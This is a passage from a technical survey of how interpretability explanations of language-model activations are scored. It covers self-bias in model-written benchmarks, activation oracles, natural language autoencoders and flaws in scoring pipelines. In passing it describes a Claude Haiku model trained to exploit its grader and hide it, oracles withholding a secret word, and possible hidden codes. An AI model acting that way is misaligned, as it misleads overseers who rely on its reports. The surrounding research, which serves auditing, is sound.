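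Repetitive writing seems to be part of the cause. The prompt asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even across topics. With the 50 most varied of the 200 texts instead of a random 50, the self-bias from the test set shrank from −0.21 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.24 to −0.20 for GPT, while Claude's went from −0.05 to +0.05.

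Self-bias was also much smaller when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, at 0.15 or less in either direction. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' better command of English. The results of their second task, answering open-ended questions, only partly support this explanation. Gemini and Claude had almost no self-bias on English questions and much more on Bemba ones, but GPT's was about −0.2 in both languages.

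In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) used human-made benchmarks as the standard. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, and defined self-bias as this ratio on the benchmark the model wrote minus the ratio on the human-made one. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model of average ability would score about 10% above average on mathematics questions it wrote itself.

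They then let the model supply one part of the test at a time. When it only reworded human questions, self-bias in mathematics was 0.021. When it chose what to ask, and OpenAI's o3-mini worded and answered the questions in place of people, self-bias was 0.025. When it only wrote the answer key for human questions, self-bias was 0.092. The largest part of the self-bias therefore came from models making the same mistakes when writing the answer key and when taking the test.

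Combining benchmarks from several models reduced self-bias to 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. Most of this drop comes from dilution. Self-bias in mathematics was still 0.10 after other corrections, so a model that writes only a third or a seventh of the questions should have about 0.033 or 0.014 left. Dilution doesn't remove mistakes that all the generators share. But mixing did more than hide the bias, because it raised the correlation with results on the human benchmark from 0.84 to 0.92.

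Both studies examined benchmarks, and neither measured the score of an explanation. The large answer-key effect applies only partly to tests of explanations, because the target model's activations still determine whether the unit fired. However, the test assumes that every example fits the explanation it came from, which is a kind of answer key. If one model writes both the explanation and the examples, it can misunderstand a term in the same way twice. The effects of wording and choice of subject apply more directly, though they were smaller in Yuan and colleagues' study. Xu and colleagues' results also suggest caution about letting one model both write the examples and act as scorer, especially for subjects it knows poorly.

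### Linear probes trained on generated dialogues

Researchers often train linear probes on generated text because real examples of dangerous behavior are rare. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B to recognize high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Four language models wrote the training dialogues. A general prompt gave them only a definition and an example, while a detailed prompt also described the kinds of dialogue in the test sets. The table shows the range of average AUCs across the four generators, with 590 training dialogues from each.

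| Concept | General prompt | Detailed prompt | Training data from the test sets' own sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| high-stakes situations | 0.84–0.90 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.98 |
| harmful replies | 0.87–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 | at least 0.98 |
| following instructions | 0.67–0.79 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.98 |

More generated data didn't always help. With Llama's dialogues from the general prompt, the instruction probe's AUC peaked at 0.78 with 80 examples and fell to 0.71 with 590. The gap also remained when Checkervarty trained and tested on a single kind of dialogue. Probes trained on real examples reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on generated examples leveled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Using prompts that a language model wrote after it was shown real examples raised that level by up to 0.23, so the original prompts were part of the problem.

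"Real" here means that the examples came from the same sources as the test sets, some of which contain model-written text. The experiment therefore compares data from those sources with generated imitations more than it compares human writing with machine writing. The probes trained on generated data also had some help from real data, which was used to decide when to stop training them.

In Checkervarty's test of transfer, a probe trained on one kind of instruction dialogue had a median AUC of 0.80 on the other kinds when all the dialogues were generated, but only 0.59 when they were real. The figures were 0.86 and 0.75 for harmful replies, and 0.98 and 0.87 for high-stakes situations. The training sets differed in size, which may explain some of the gap. But someone who checked a probe only on generated dialogues would have concluded that it generalized much better than it did on real ones.

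The test dialogues came mostly from existing datasets rather than from conversations with Gemma, so they don't show how well the probes would work on-policy, on text the target model produces. Checkervarty cites Kirch and colleagues, who found that how training data is generated matters most for behaviors defined by a reply's intent rather than its surface form. Deception would be one such behavior.

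### Emotion vectors from model-written stories

A concept vector is a direction that researchers compute by averaging activations on examples of a concept. In 2026, Anthropic reported vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, built from stories in which characters feel an emotion that the text never names. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the method on two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They averaged the activations over nine stories per emotion to get u, then removed the main directions p₁, p₂, … along which neutral texts vary:

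v = u − Σ (u · pₖ) pₖ

Each of the two models wrote a full set of stories and processed both sets, so the team could separate the effect of the writer from that of the target model. They then compared the two main axes of variation among the emotion vectors with human ratings of emotion words. Valence, how pleasant an emotion is, correlated clearly with the ratings whichever model wrote the stories, with peak correlations of 0.72 to 0.83. The correlation for arousal, how intense or calming an emotion is, depended on which model wrote them. With Apertus's stories the peak correlation was 0.17 for Apertus and 0.21 for Gemma, and with Gemma's stories it was 0.45 and 0.41.

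A researcher who had only Apertus's stories might have concluded that neither model represents arousal strongly. The human ratings came from outside both models, but they couldn't make up for stories that contained too few signs of arousal. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest using texts independent of any model as a stronger control.

A story's vocabulary can reveal an emotion even when the emotion word is forbidden. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applied the same story-writing rule to twelve emotions and represented each story by the average of its static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. These averages separated each emotion from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, even on new topics. They were enough to pick the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% by guessing. A story about grief presumably contains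 words such as "funeral". Success on such stories therefore doesn't show that a language model represents an emotion in any stronger sense than static word vectors do.

*Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, used this method to build 23 emotion vectors in Llama 3.1 8B from 2,875 stories by Claude Opus 4.5. The set had five stories for each combination of emotion and topic, so no emotion could become linked to one subject. This doesn't control for the way Claude writes about each emotion, and the testimony was also model-written.

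### Finding what a corpus missed

Generated examples can also go beyond what people or corpora would supply. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built DAFI, an AI agent that interprets SAE features. One of its tools, short-context probing, puts every token in the target model's vocabulary into a short template and records which ones activate the feature. Gemma 2 2B requires 255,994 of these very short texts. Because the scan covers every token, it doesn't depend on what a language model or anyone else thinks the concept is.

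Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features, had 45 activating examples for one feature, mostly with the English word "the". The scan found 22 activating tokens that were not in those examples, including "InThe", the Italian "nel" and "nella" ("in the"), and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. For another feature, the scan found "endforeach", a programming keyword that was also missing from the available examples. It was one of the two strongest tokens in all six templates. The underlying corpus may contain these tokens, but an explainer given only the published examples would have missed them.

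Many features need context, so scanning single tokens can miss them. One feature didn't respond to any token in the vocabulary until the agent put "Despite" in front. Then 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless".

On 100 features, explanations that started from a scan had a final score of 88.5%, compared with 91.4% for those that started from Neuronpedia's examples. The scan used less text for a single feature, about 0.59 million tokens on average instead of 4.72 million. But for all 100 features it used 86% more than a corpus pass, which can serve every feature at once.

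The scores themselves come from a generated-example test. A language model writes prompts that should activate the feature according to the explanation, and similar "boundary" prompts that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates:

score = 2 × Act × Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

Act is the share of the first group that activates the feature, and Bnd is the share of the boundary prompts that doesn't activate it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both explained the features and did the main evaluation, and the agent could revise an explanation and its prompts for up to ten rounds. Liu and colleagues had another model recheck the judgments about the features' effects on output, but not this score.

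The "in the" feature shows what such a test can miss. The agent's most specific explanation, Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", scored a perfect 1.0 on both parts. But the strongest token in the scan was the English "InThe", with an activation of 40, compared with about 22 for the strongest Italian token. A boundary prompt with "InThe" would probably have refuted the explanation. The perfect score suggests that the language model that wrote the test didn't include one, even though the scan had already found the token.

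## Explainers trained on another model's guesses

The explainers described so far read passages of text and describe one unit. Two newer tools put the activations themselves into a language model, which then describes what the target model has encoded at one point in a text. Researchers can't train this language model on activations paired with correct descriptions, because finding those descriptions is the problem they want the tool to solve. Instead they use questions about the surrounding text, or another model's guesses about what the activations encode.

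### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning copies of four target models. A question might read "Is this a positive sentiment?", with one placeholder token in front of it for each activation. In an early layer, the method adds the target model's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, after scaling v to the same length:

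h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. In the largest group, about 600,000 examples, the task is to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

In nearly all of these examples, a reader could work out the answer from the text without the activations. An oracle can therefore do well in training without learning how the target model uses the text. Its value to an auditor depends on whether what it learns generalizes to information that the text doesn't contain.

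### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only these paragraphs and predicts the activation, giving ĥ. The two train together, with the verbalizer earning a higher reward the closer ĥ comes to h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

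FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always predicting h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the reconstructor's squared error is 30% of the error from always predicting h̄, the FVE is 0.7.

This check is less independent than it looks. The reconstruction has to match a real activation, but as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the objective doesn't require the description to be readable or related in meaning to that activation. If the verbalizer wrote "banana" for every text about tax law, the reconstructor could learn to turn "banana" into a typical tax-law activation.

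The descriptions get their initial form from another model's guesses. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word, so the team begins with a "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 reads texts cut off at random points and lists the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, focusing on what that model must be "thinking about". Claude never sees the activations. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the lists. The team acknowledges that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces "unknown biases".

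The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and training the two models together raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. During this joint training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it learned from Claude. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that the descriptions stay in fluent English because of this penalty and the warm start, not because of the reconstruction score.

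### Changing Claude's guesses

In July 2026, researchers reported an experiment that used deliberately bad guesses from Claude. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code and changed only the instructions to Claude. Their control, with the normal instructions, reached an FVE of 0.70.

In the first test, every guess ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its descriptions. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of the 780 joint training steps. Descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes wastes some of them because it gives the reconstructor no information about the activation.

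For the second test, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, using devices such as comparisons to the city's merchant networks. The effect faded almost as fast, with only 9% of descriptions mentioning Carthage after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. By the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, one of them about a graduate of Carthage College, and neither was affectionate.

The third test had a very different result. Claude had to write false statements related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, it wrote that they came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, another Claude model, Opus 4.8, split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged whether each was true of its text. The researchers call the claims that were true of the text "plausible", because nobody knows what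 would be true of the activation.

| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA trained on false guesses reconstructed activations almost as well as the control, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Both would have passed an FVE threshold of 0.65. Joint training removed the Carthage material because it didn't help reconstruction, but kept false statements that vary with the text because those can help. Even with normal guesses, joint training made the descriptions less accurate.

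The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that a few true details are enough. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it invented everything else, and the last paragraph of a description, which deals with that word, matters most for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the last paragraphs of Claude's guesses reached an FVE of 0.67. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides further support from a different model, Qwen3-8B. A reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of the text and no description reached 0.64.

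The other explanation is that the false claims work as a code. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about crafts and another about sport, the reconstructor can learn which falsehood goes with which subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which makes a code in the exact wording unlikely. These tests don't rule out a code made of false statements, because "Portuguese fishing villages" would carry the same signal in French.

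The experiment covered one fairly small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of what Anthropic used for the same model. Claude also wrote the guesses and judged the results, so the guesses and judgments may share mistakes, as in the benchmarks that models write for themselves. But Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, have since found a similar figure using another company's model. They had a DeepSeek model check the claims of Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and the text supported 7.4% of them by that model's grading. The texts and grading rules differed, so the match with 7.6% is partly luck, but the low rate doesn't seem to depend on using Claude as the judge.

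### Accurate themes, unreliable details

Anthropic reports better figures for its much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. About 64% of claims about a text's theme were supported, compared with 28% of claims about a named person or thing and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. This NLA had an FVE of 0.61, while the small control had a higher FVE of 0.70 even though only 7.6% of its claims were plausible. The models and judges were different, but the comparison gives no reason to treat a high FVE as a sign of accuracy.

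Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several positions in a text. They found that recurring claims were more often true. Deleting a true claim also hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim. These findings cover only claims about the text. Nobody can check claims about the model's thoughts in the same way, and recurrence is weaker evidence for them because a habit learned from Claude's guesses could also recur at every position.

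The original paper reported that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that it rose. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects increased with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Both grew during training, so the correlations don't show that one caused the other. The descriptions also became more useful. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, yet a judge that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

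Useful descriptions can contain many false claims because identifying an activation is easier than describing it correctly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this difference on one released NLA, using its reconstructor as the judge. An activation's own description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions written for other conversations. It won only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points) against a copy of itself with one claim made false, which is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. The test treats the verbalizer's original text as true, which is generous given how many false claims such texts contain.

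### Text inversion

Even a correct description may be based only on the text. In text inversion, a tool recovers the words near an activation and bases its answer on them, as anyone who had read the text could do. Activation oracles are especially prone to this because more than half of their training consists of recovering nearby words.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ask whether such tools reveal anything that the input doesn't in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first posted in 2025). They call information privileged if it can be found in a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. One tool they tested, a forerunner of activation oracles, was trained only on questions about system prompts.

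The first test used a benchmark from earlier papers, with questions such as which currency a country uses. The earlier tool, reading the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, answered 64% correctly. The same Llama model also scored 64% when given the text and the question but no activations. With Mistral's Ministral 8B, the model scored 68% from the text alone, while the tool scored 61% from the activations. High scores on this benchmark are therefore not evidence that a tool reads anything beyond the input text.

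The team then tested whether text inversion was feasible. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. The copy's answers averaged 64% accuracy over the six kinds of question, about the same as the forerunner's.

In a third test, the team taught target models facts about fictional people, such as their home country and favorite food, and collected activations from prompts that contained the names but not the facts. When the facts fit the stereotypes suggested by the names, the forerunner got 72% of the countries right. When the team shuffled the facts among the people, the forerunner got 3% right, and its answers matched the stereotypes better than the new facts. It got nothing right when the countries and foods were invented.

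They also reversed the roles, so that the tool knew the invented facts and the target model did not. A tool that reported only what was in the activations should have found none of these facts, but this one gave answers that matched them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question probably had ten or fewer possible answers, so guessing would account for part of this. The higher figures suggest that the tool was reporting its own knowledge as if it were the target model's.

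Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test of fictional people using oracles trained on their broader data. When the prompt contained only a name, their oracles for open models recovered about 14% of the facts, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%. This is better than the forerunner's result, but the open target models could state over 80% of the facts when asked directly.

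*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released oracles for Qwen3 on three tasks where nearby text doesn't help, and found them at or near chance on all three:

- Before the model answered an arithmetic problem, the oracle had to predict the answer. It kept giving numbers such as 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369.
- The oracle had to recognize reasoning that a user's stated preference had swayed, although the reasoning never mentioned the user.
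- The oracle had to notice when a puzzle lacked necessary information. The researchers took activations from identical words in complete and incomplete versions, and it gave the same verdict on both in 53 of 54 cases.

The same study tested the oracle on topics that Chinese models censor, such as the persecution of Falun Gong. The oracle revealed more without activations than with them. It is a copy of Qwen, so it already contained the facts, and its training had apparently weakened the censorship. The study recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations, which serves the same purpose as an explanation-free baseline.

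### Better questions, judges and rewards

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) replaced the questions about system prompts with questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude split a target model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations for that part. This change raised the score on the team's own benchmark, where 0 means chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. Also using more layers, text written by the target model, and a stronger injection of the activations raised it to 0.435.

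Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal, but say the oracle became much more pleasant to use and gave fewer vague answers. Sonnet never sees the activations, so the new questions still depend on its guesses about what they might contain. In an early control run, a model that received the preceding text instead of the activations did about as well as the oracle, though the team doesn't consider this result reliable.

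They also dispute one of the negative results. On a similar task about swayed reasoning, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its AUC was 0.83. It usually answered "No", but gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct. This can't fully explain the negative result, because the earlier study also measured AUC and got 0.60 at best.

Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for 50 extra steps with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge, rewarding claims that fitted the text and penalizing false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, with little loss on other tests. When they used a penalty for false claims throughout training, the verbalizer became vague instead. For a notice about a Korean language program at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the penalized one wrote "likely university setting". The judge ignores claims it can't check, including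 any about the model's inner state, so this training doesn't directly improve the accuracy of the claims that auditors most want to trust.

Lek and colleagues changed the reward itself. When all activations have length 1, the smallest average error that a reconstructor can reach from a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all activations that z could describe. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right average to zero, so the error is no lower than with no description and the verbalizer gains nothing. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the copy could be either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" settles it, and the verbalizer earns a reward.

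Compared with the researchers' reruns of the original method, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, while the descriptions stayed about as useful. Most claims were still unsupported. The new reward also favors whatever helps predict the activation, so it can still reinforce false claims that improve the prediction.

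### Recovering hidden information

Some results are hard to explain by text inversion. In the game Taboo, researchers fine-tune a model to hint at a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle, which was trained only on the original model, named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran NLAs on three such models with the same text and got three different answers. Because the text was identical, the differences must have come from the activations.

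Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA descriptions can reveal things that a model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways they asked, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the information was available to a stronger reader. Some of Qwen's gain may also come from the warm start, in which the verbalizer learned from Claude Sonnet 4.6 how to describe texts. Training a copy of Qwen on Sonnet's guesses, but with the text as its input, would show how much of the gain came from Sonnet.

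Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it, and to hide that it did so. AI agents with an NLA could find the root cause of this behavior without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. The team built the NLA from the altered model, so the verbalizer may have drawn on its memory of the training documents rather than on the activations. That would matter less here than in the tests by Li and colleagues, because the verbalizer's memory was a copy of the target model's.

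But building the tool from the suspect model can also hide the answer. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles trained on a model with a secret word became worse at naming that word but could still name others. A linear probe could find the word inside the oracles, so they had received the information but didn't report it.

Recovering a secret is also different from predicting behavior. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which neither NLAs nor similar tools improved predictions of how editing a prompt would change a model's answers.

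Asking an oracle the same question many times helps separate knowledge from guesses. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that agreement among twenty sampled answers was the best-calibrated measure of confidence when an oracle answers in its own words. In Bauer and colleagues' Taboo test, 46.6% of single answers were correct. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases. Agreement can't reveal an error that every sample shares, and the oracles that suppressed a secret word were usually confident in their wrong answers. An oracle that had trained on the original model, or on a model with a different secret, recovered the word more often.

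## Scorers that succeed without the explanation

Running an activation oracle without activations shows how much of its performance doesn't depend on them. An explanation can be checked the same way, by running the test without it. If a simple rule does just as well on the same items, a high score is no evidence that the explanation is right. The score may come from how the pipeline builds its items, what the scorer already knows about the task, or mistakes the scorer shares with the explainer or the answer key.

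### Marks that give away the answer

In a fuzzing test, the marks can reveal the right answer. Chen examined 1,001 of the fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia cuts most activating passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the strongest token is usually the ninth, and the software always marks it. In non-activating passages, the software picks positions at random but restarts from the same seed each time. The marks therefore fall in the same places in all these passages, almost never on the ninth token.

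A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, ignoring both the text and the explanation, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models used as scorers averaged 0.838.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks in non-activating passages were spread at random, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly better than the language models. But a second rule, which only counts the marks and ignores where they are, reached 0.969. It works because the software uses a stricter threshold when it marks activating passages, which had 1.9 marks on average, compared with 3.6 for non-activating ones.

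Changing the pipeline can remove one clue and leave another. In Neuronpedia's newer tests on Gemma 2 2B, the strongest token can appear anywhere in a 127-token passage, and the rule about the center token scored only 0.552. The counting rule still scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, though this result covers just 12 features. The current version of delphi no longer centers its passages by default, but it always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in a non-activating passage. A rule that answers "yes" when that token is unmarked scored 0.978. SAEBench avoids the problem by using detection, which doesn't mark tokens.

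### The most that marks can reveal

Chen also worked out the highest score that any rule based only on the marks can reach. Let y₊ be the share of activating items for which the rule answers "yes", and y₋ the share of non-activating items for which it does. Balanced accuracy is then

BA = ½(y₊ + 1 − y₋) = ½(1 + y₊ − y₋)

The rule's answer depends only on the marks, so y₊ − y₋ can't be larger than the biggest difference between the two groups in how often any pattern, or set of patterns, of marks occurs. This biggest difference is the total variation distance, TV, which gives

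BA ≤ ½(1 + TV)

Suppose every non-activating passage has four marks, while 50% of activating passages have one, 40% have two and 10% have four. For counts, TV is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½(|0.5 − 0| + |0.4 − 0| + |0.1 − 1|) = 0.9

The limit is therefore 0.95, and the rule "yes unless there are four marks" reaches it. The counting rule scored 0.969 on Neuronpedia, which implies an average TV of at least 0.94, so the two groups hardly overlapped in their number of marks.

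If both groups had the same distribution of marks, TV would be 0 and every such rule would score 0.5. A pipeline could do this by copying the marks from a randomly chosen activating passage onto each non-activating passage of the same length. Chen derived this solution but hasn't built it. The marked words would still differ between the groups, because the copied marks would often fall on common words such as "of", while many features fire on more distinctive words. A scorer could do better than chance without reading the explanation by answering "yes" whenever a distinctive word is marked.

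### Test examples that the explainer has seen

While reproducing delphi's sampling, Chen found that, for every feature, 10 of the 50 test examples had also been shown to the explainer. The software resets its random seed to the same value before drawing each set, so the draws overlap.

Reusing examples is the same double dipping that Kriegeskorte and colleagues found in brain-scan studies. If an explanation fits all 10 of the reused examples and 60% of the other 40, it appears to fit 68% of all 50. Chen reports the overlap but not its effect on scores. Researchers can easily avoid the overlap by taking the two sets from different documents.

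### Inflated scores and feature rankings

The language models that scored Neuronpedia's features could have used the position of the marks, but there is little sign that they did. They scored well below the rule that relied on position. Chen also looked at the items where that rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three language models. In 11 of each 16, the feature was active but the center token was unmarked, and the models correctly answered "yes" to 9 or 10. In the other 5, the center token was marked but the feature was inactive, and the models correctly answered "no" every time. It is less clear whether the models used the number of marks, because their accuracy tended to be higher on features where the counting rule worked well.

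Chen then tested whether centered passages change which features look well explained. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. For 49 features, Jev predicted activations on Neuronpedia's passages and on 64-token passages that Chen had cut from web text at random offsets. Chen had decided in advance to report harm if Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages followed the scores of a simple rule, "only the center token is active", more closely than Jev's own scores on the new passages.

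Instead, the rank correlation was higher with the new passages (0.73) than with the simple rule (0.51). Under the criteria set in advance, the verdict was that a geometry confound was present but had not been shown to harm the ranking.

This test doesn't establish that the rankings are sound. Chen applied the same criterion to artificial rankings, and it first detected harm when the centering effect made up 60% of the mixture, so the test could miss a smaller distortion. The test also used only one scorer and one SAE.

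Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on the new ones, with lower scores for 44 of the 49 features. The new passages were longer and included more random text, which may account for part of the drop. Comparisons between features within one pipeline may therefore be fairly reliable, but an explanation that scores 0.48 in one pipeline could be no better than one that scores 0.33 in another.

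### Telling passages apart and telling tokens apart

Simulation scores have a similar weakness because they are computed on the mixture of top-activating and random passages that Bills and colleagues introduced. A simulator can do fairly well by predicting high values throughout the top passages and low values throughout the random ones, without knowing which tokens matter. In OpenAI's published files, each neuron's five top passages come first. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 elsewhere had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw this order, so its simulations could not have used it. The comparison shows how much of the available score depends only on recognizing the top passages.

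Chen separates the two skills with the formula

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. η is the square root of the share of the true activations' variance that lies between passages, and η̂ is the same quantity for the predictions. The first term rises when the predictions pick out the right tokens within passages, and the second rises when they pick out the right passages.

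On the passages cut at random offsets, the first term contributed 0.285 of Jev's score of 0.331. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, Jev scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4, but 0.027 of this lead came from the second term. Reporting only the total would make Jev look better at identifying tokens than it is.

### Shuffled explanations and retrained scorers

To test whether a scorer uses an explanation, researchers can give it a different feature's explanation. With these shuffled explanations, Jev's average on the new passages fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and that of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Always predicting activity at the same position, with the best position chosen afterward, scored 0.015. Both models therefore used the explanations, and the passages no longer had a position clue that worked across features.

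The control has to use the same items as the original test. Van der Ben and colleagues found such large differences between samples of passages that a shuffled score from another sample would be hard to interpret.

Leaving the explanation blank only when testing a scorer can be a badly misleading control. Chen trained a small language model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens a feature fires on, given the feature's explanation. It scored 0.526 on features it hadn't trained on, and kept only 12% of this score when the explanation was replaced with a blank. That drop suggests that the model depended almost entirely on the explanation, but when Chen trained the same kind of model with blanks from the start, it reached 0.438, or 83% of the original score.

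The first model did badly with a blank explanation because it had never seen one in training, not because the passages lacked other clues. With shuffled explanations, the model kept 31% of its score, an intermediate result. Shuffling measures how much a particular scorer uses the explanation. To measure how much of the score is achievable without the explanation, researchers need to build the best rule or model they can that never receives it.

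Beating a shuffled explanation is also easy. For the "stop" feature, the shuffled explanation might be about web addresses, and both "the word 'stop'" and "'stop' after 'don't'" would easily beat it, although the first is too broad and the second too narrow. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) deals with explanations such as "plural nouns" that fit many features equally well. It proposes comparing each feature with its neighbors, the features that fire on the most similar sets of texts. The scorer must tell texts that activate the feature from texts that activate a neighbor. An explanation that is true of both gets about 0.5, however well it predicts the feature in an ordinary test. With eight neighbors per feature, this takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score.

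### Scorers that already know the task

Some tests ask the scorer to predict what the target model will answer rather than when a unit fires. An explanation is useful in this sense if it helps someone predict the target model's answers, a property called simulatability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures it as a difference:

Sim = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

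The second term comes from a separate model trained on the same examples without explanations. Subtracting it matters because a capable scorer may be able to predict most answers by doing the task itself.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, measured how well a scorer can do without the explanation. Their target models were text classifiers for tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a biography or judging whether a film review was positive. The scorers were language models with up to 15 billion parameters. The classifier was right on half of the test items, so a scorer that always gave the correct answer would match it 50% of the time.

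In the barest version of the test, the scorer received only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behavior. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even if it matched every one of the classifier's correct answers, it would also have to match 40% of the wrong ones to reach that score:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The scorer had no information about the classifier, so it must have found some of the same texts confusing and made the same mistakes.

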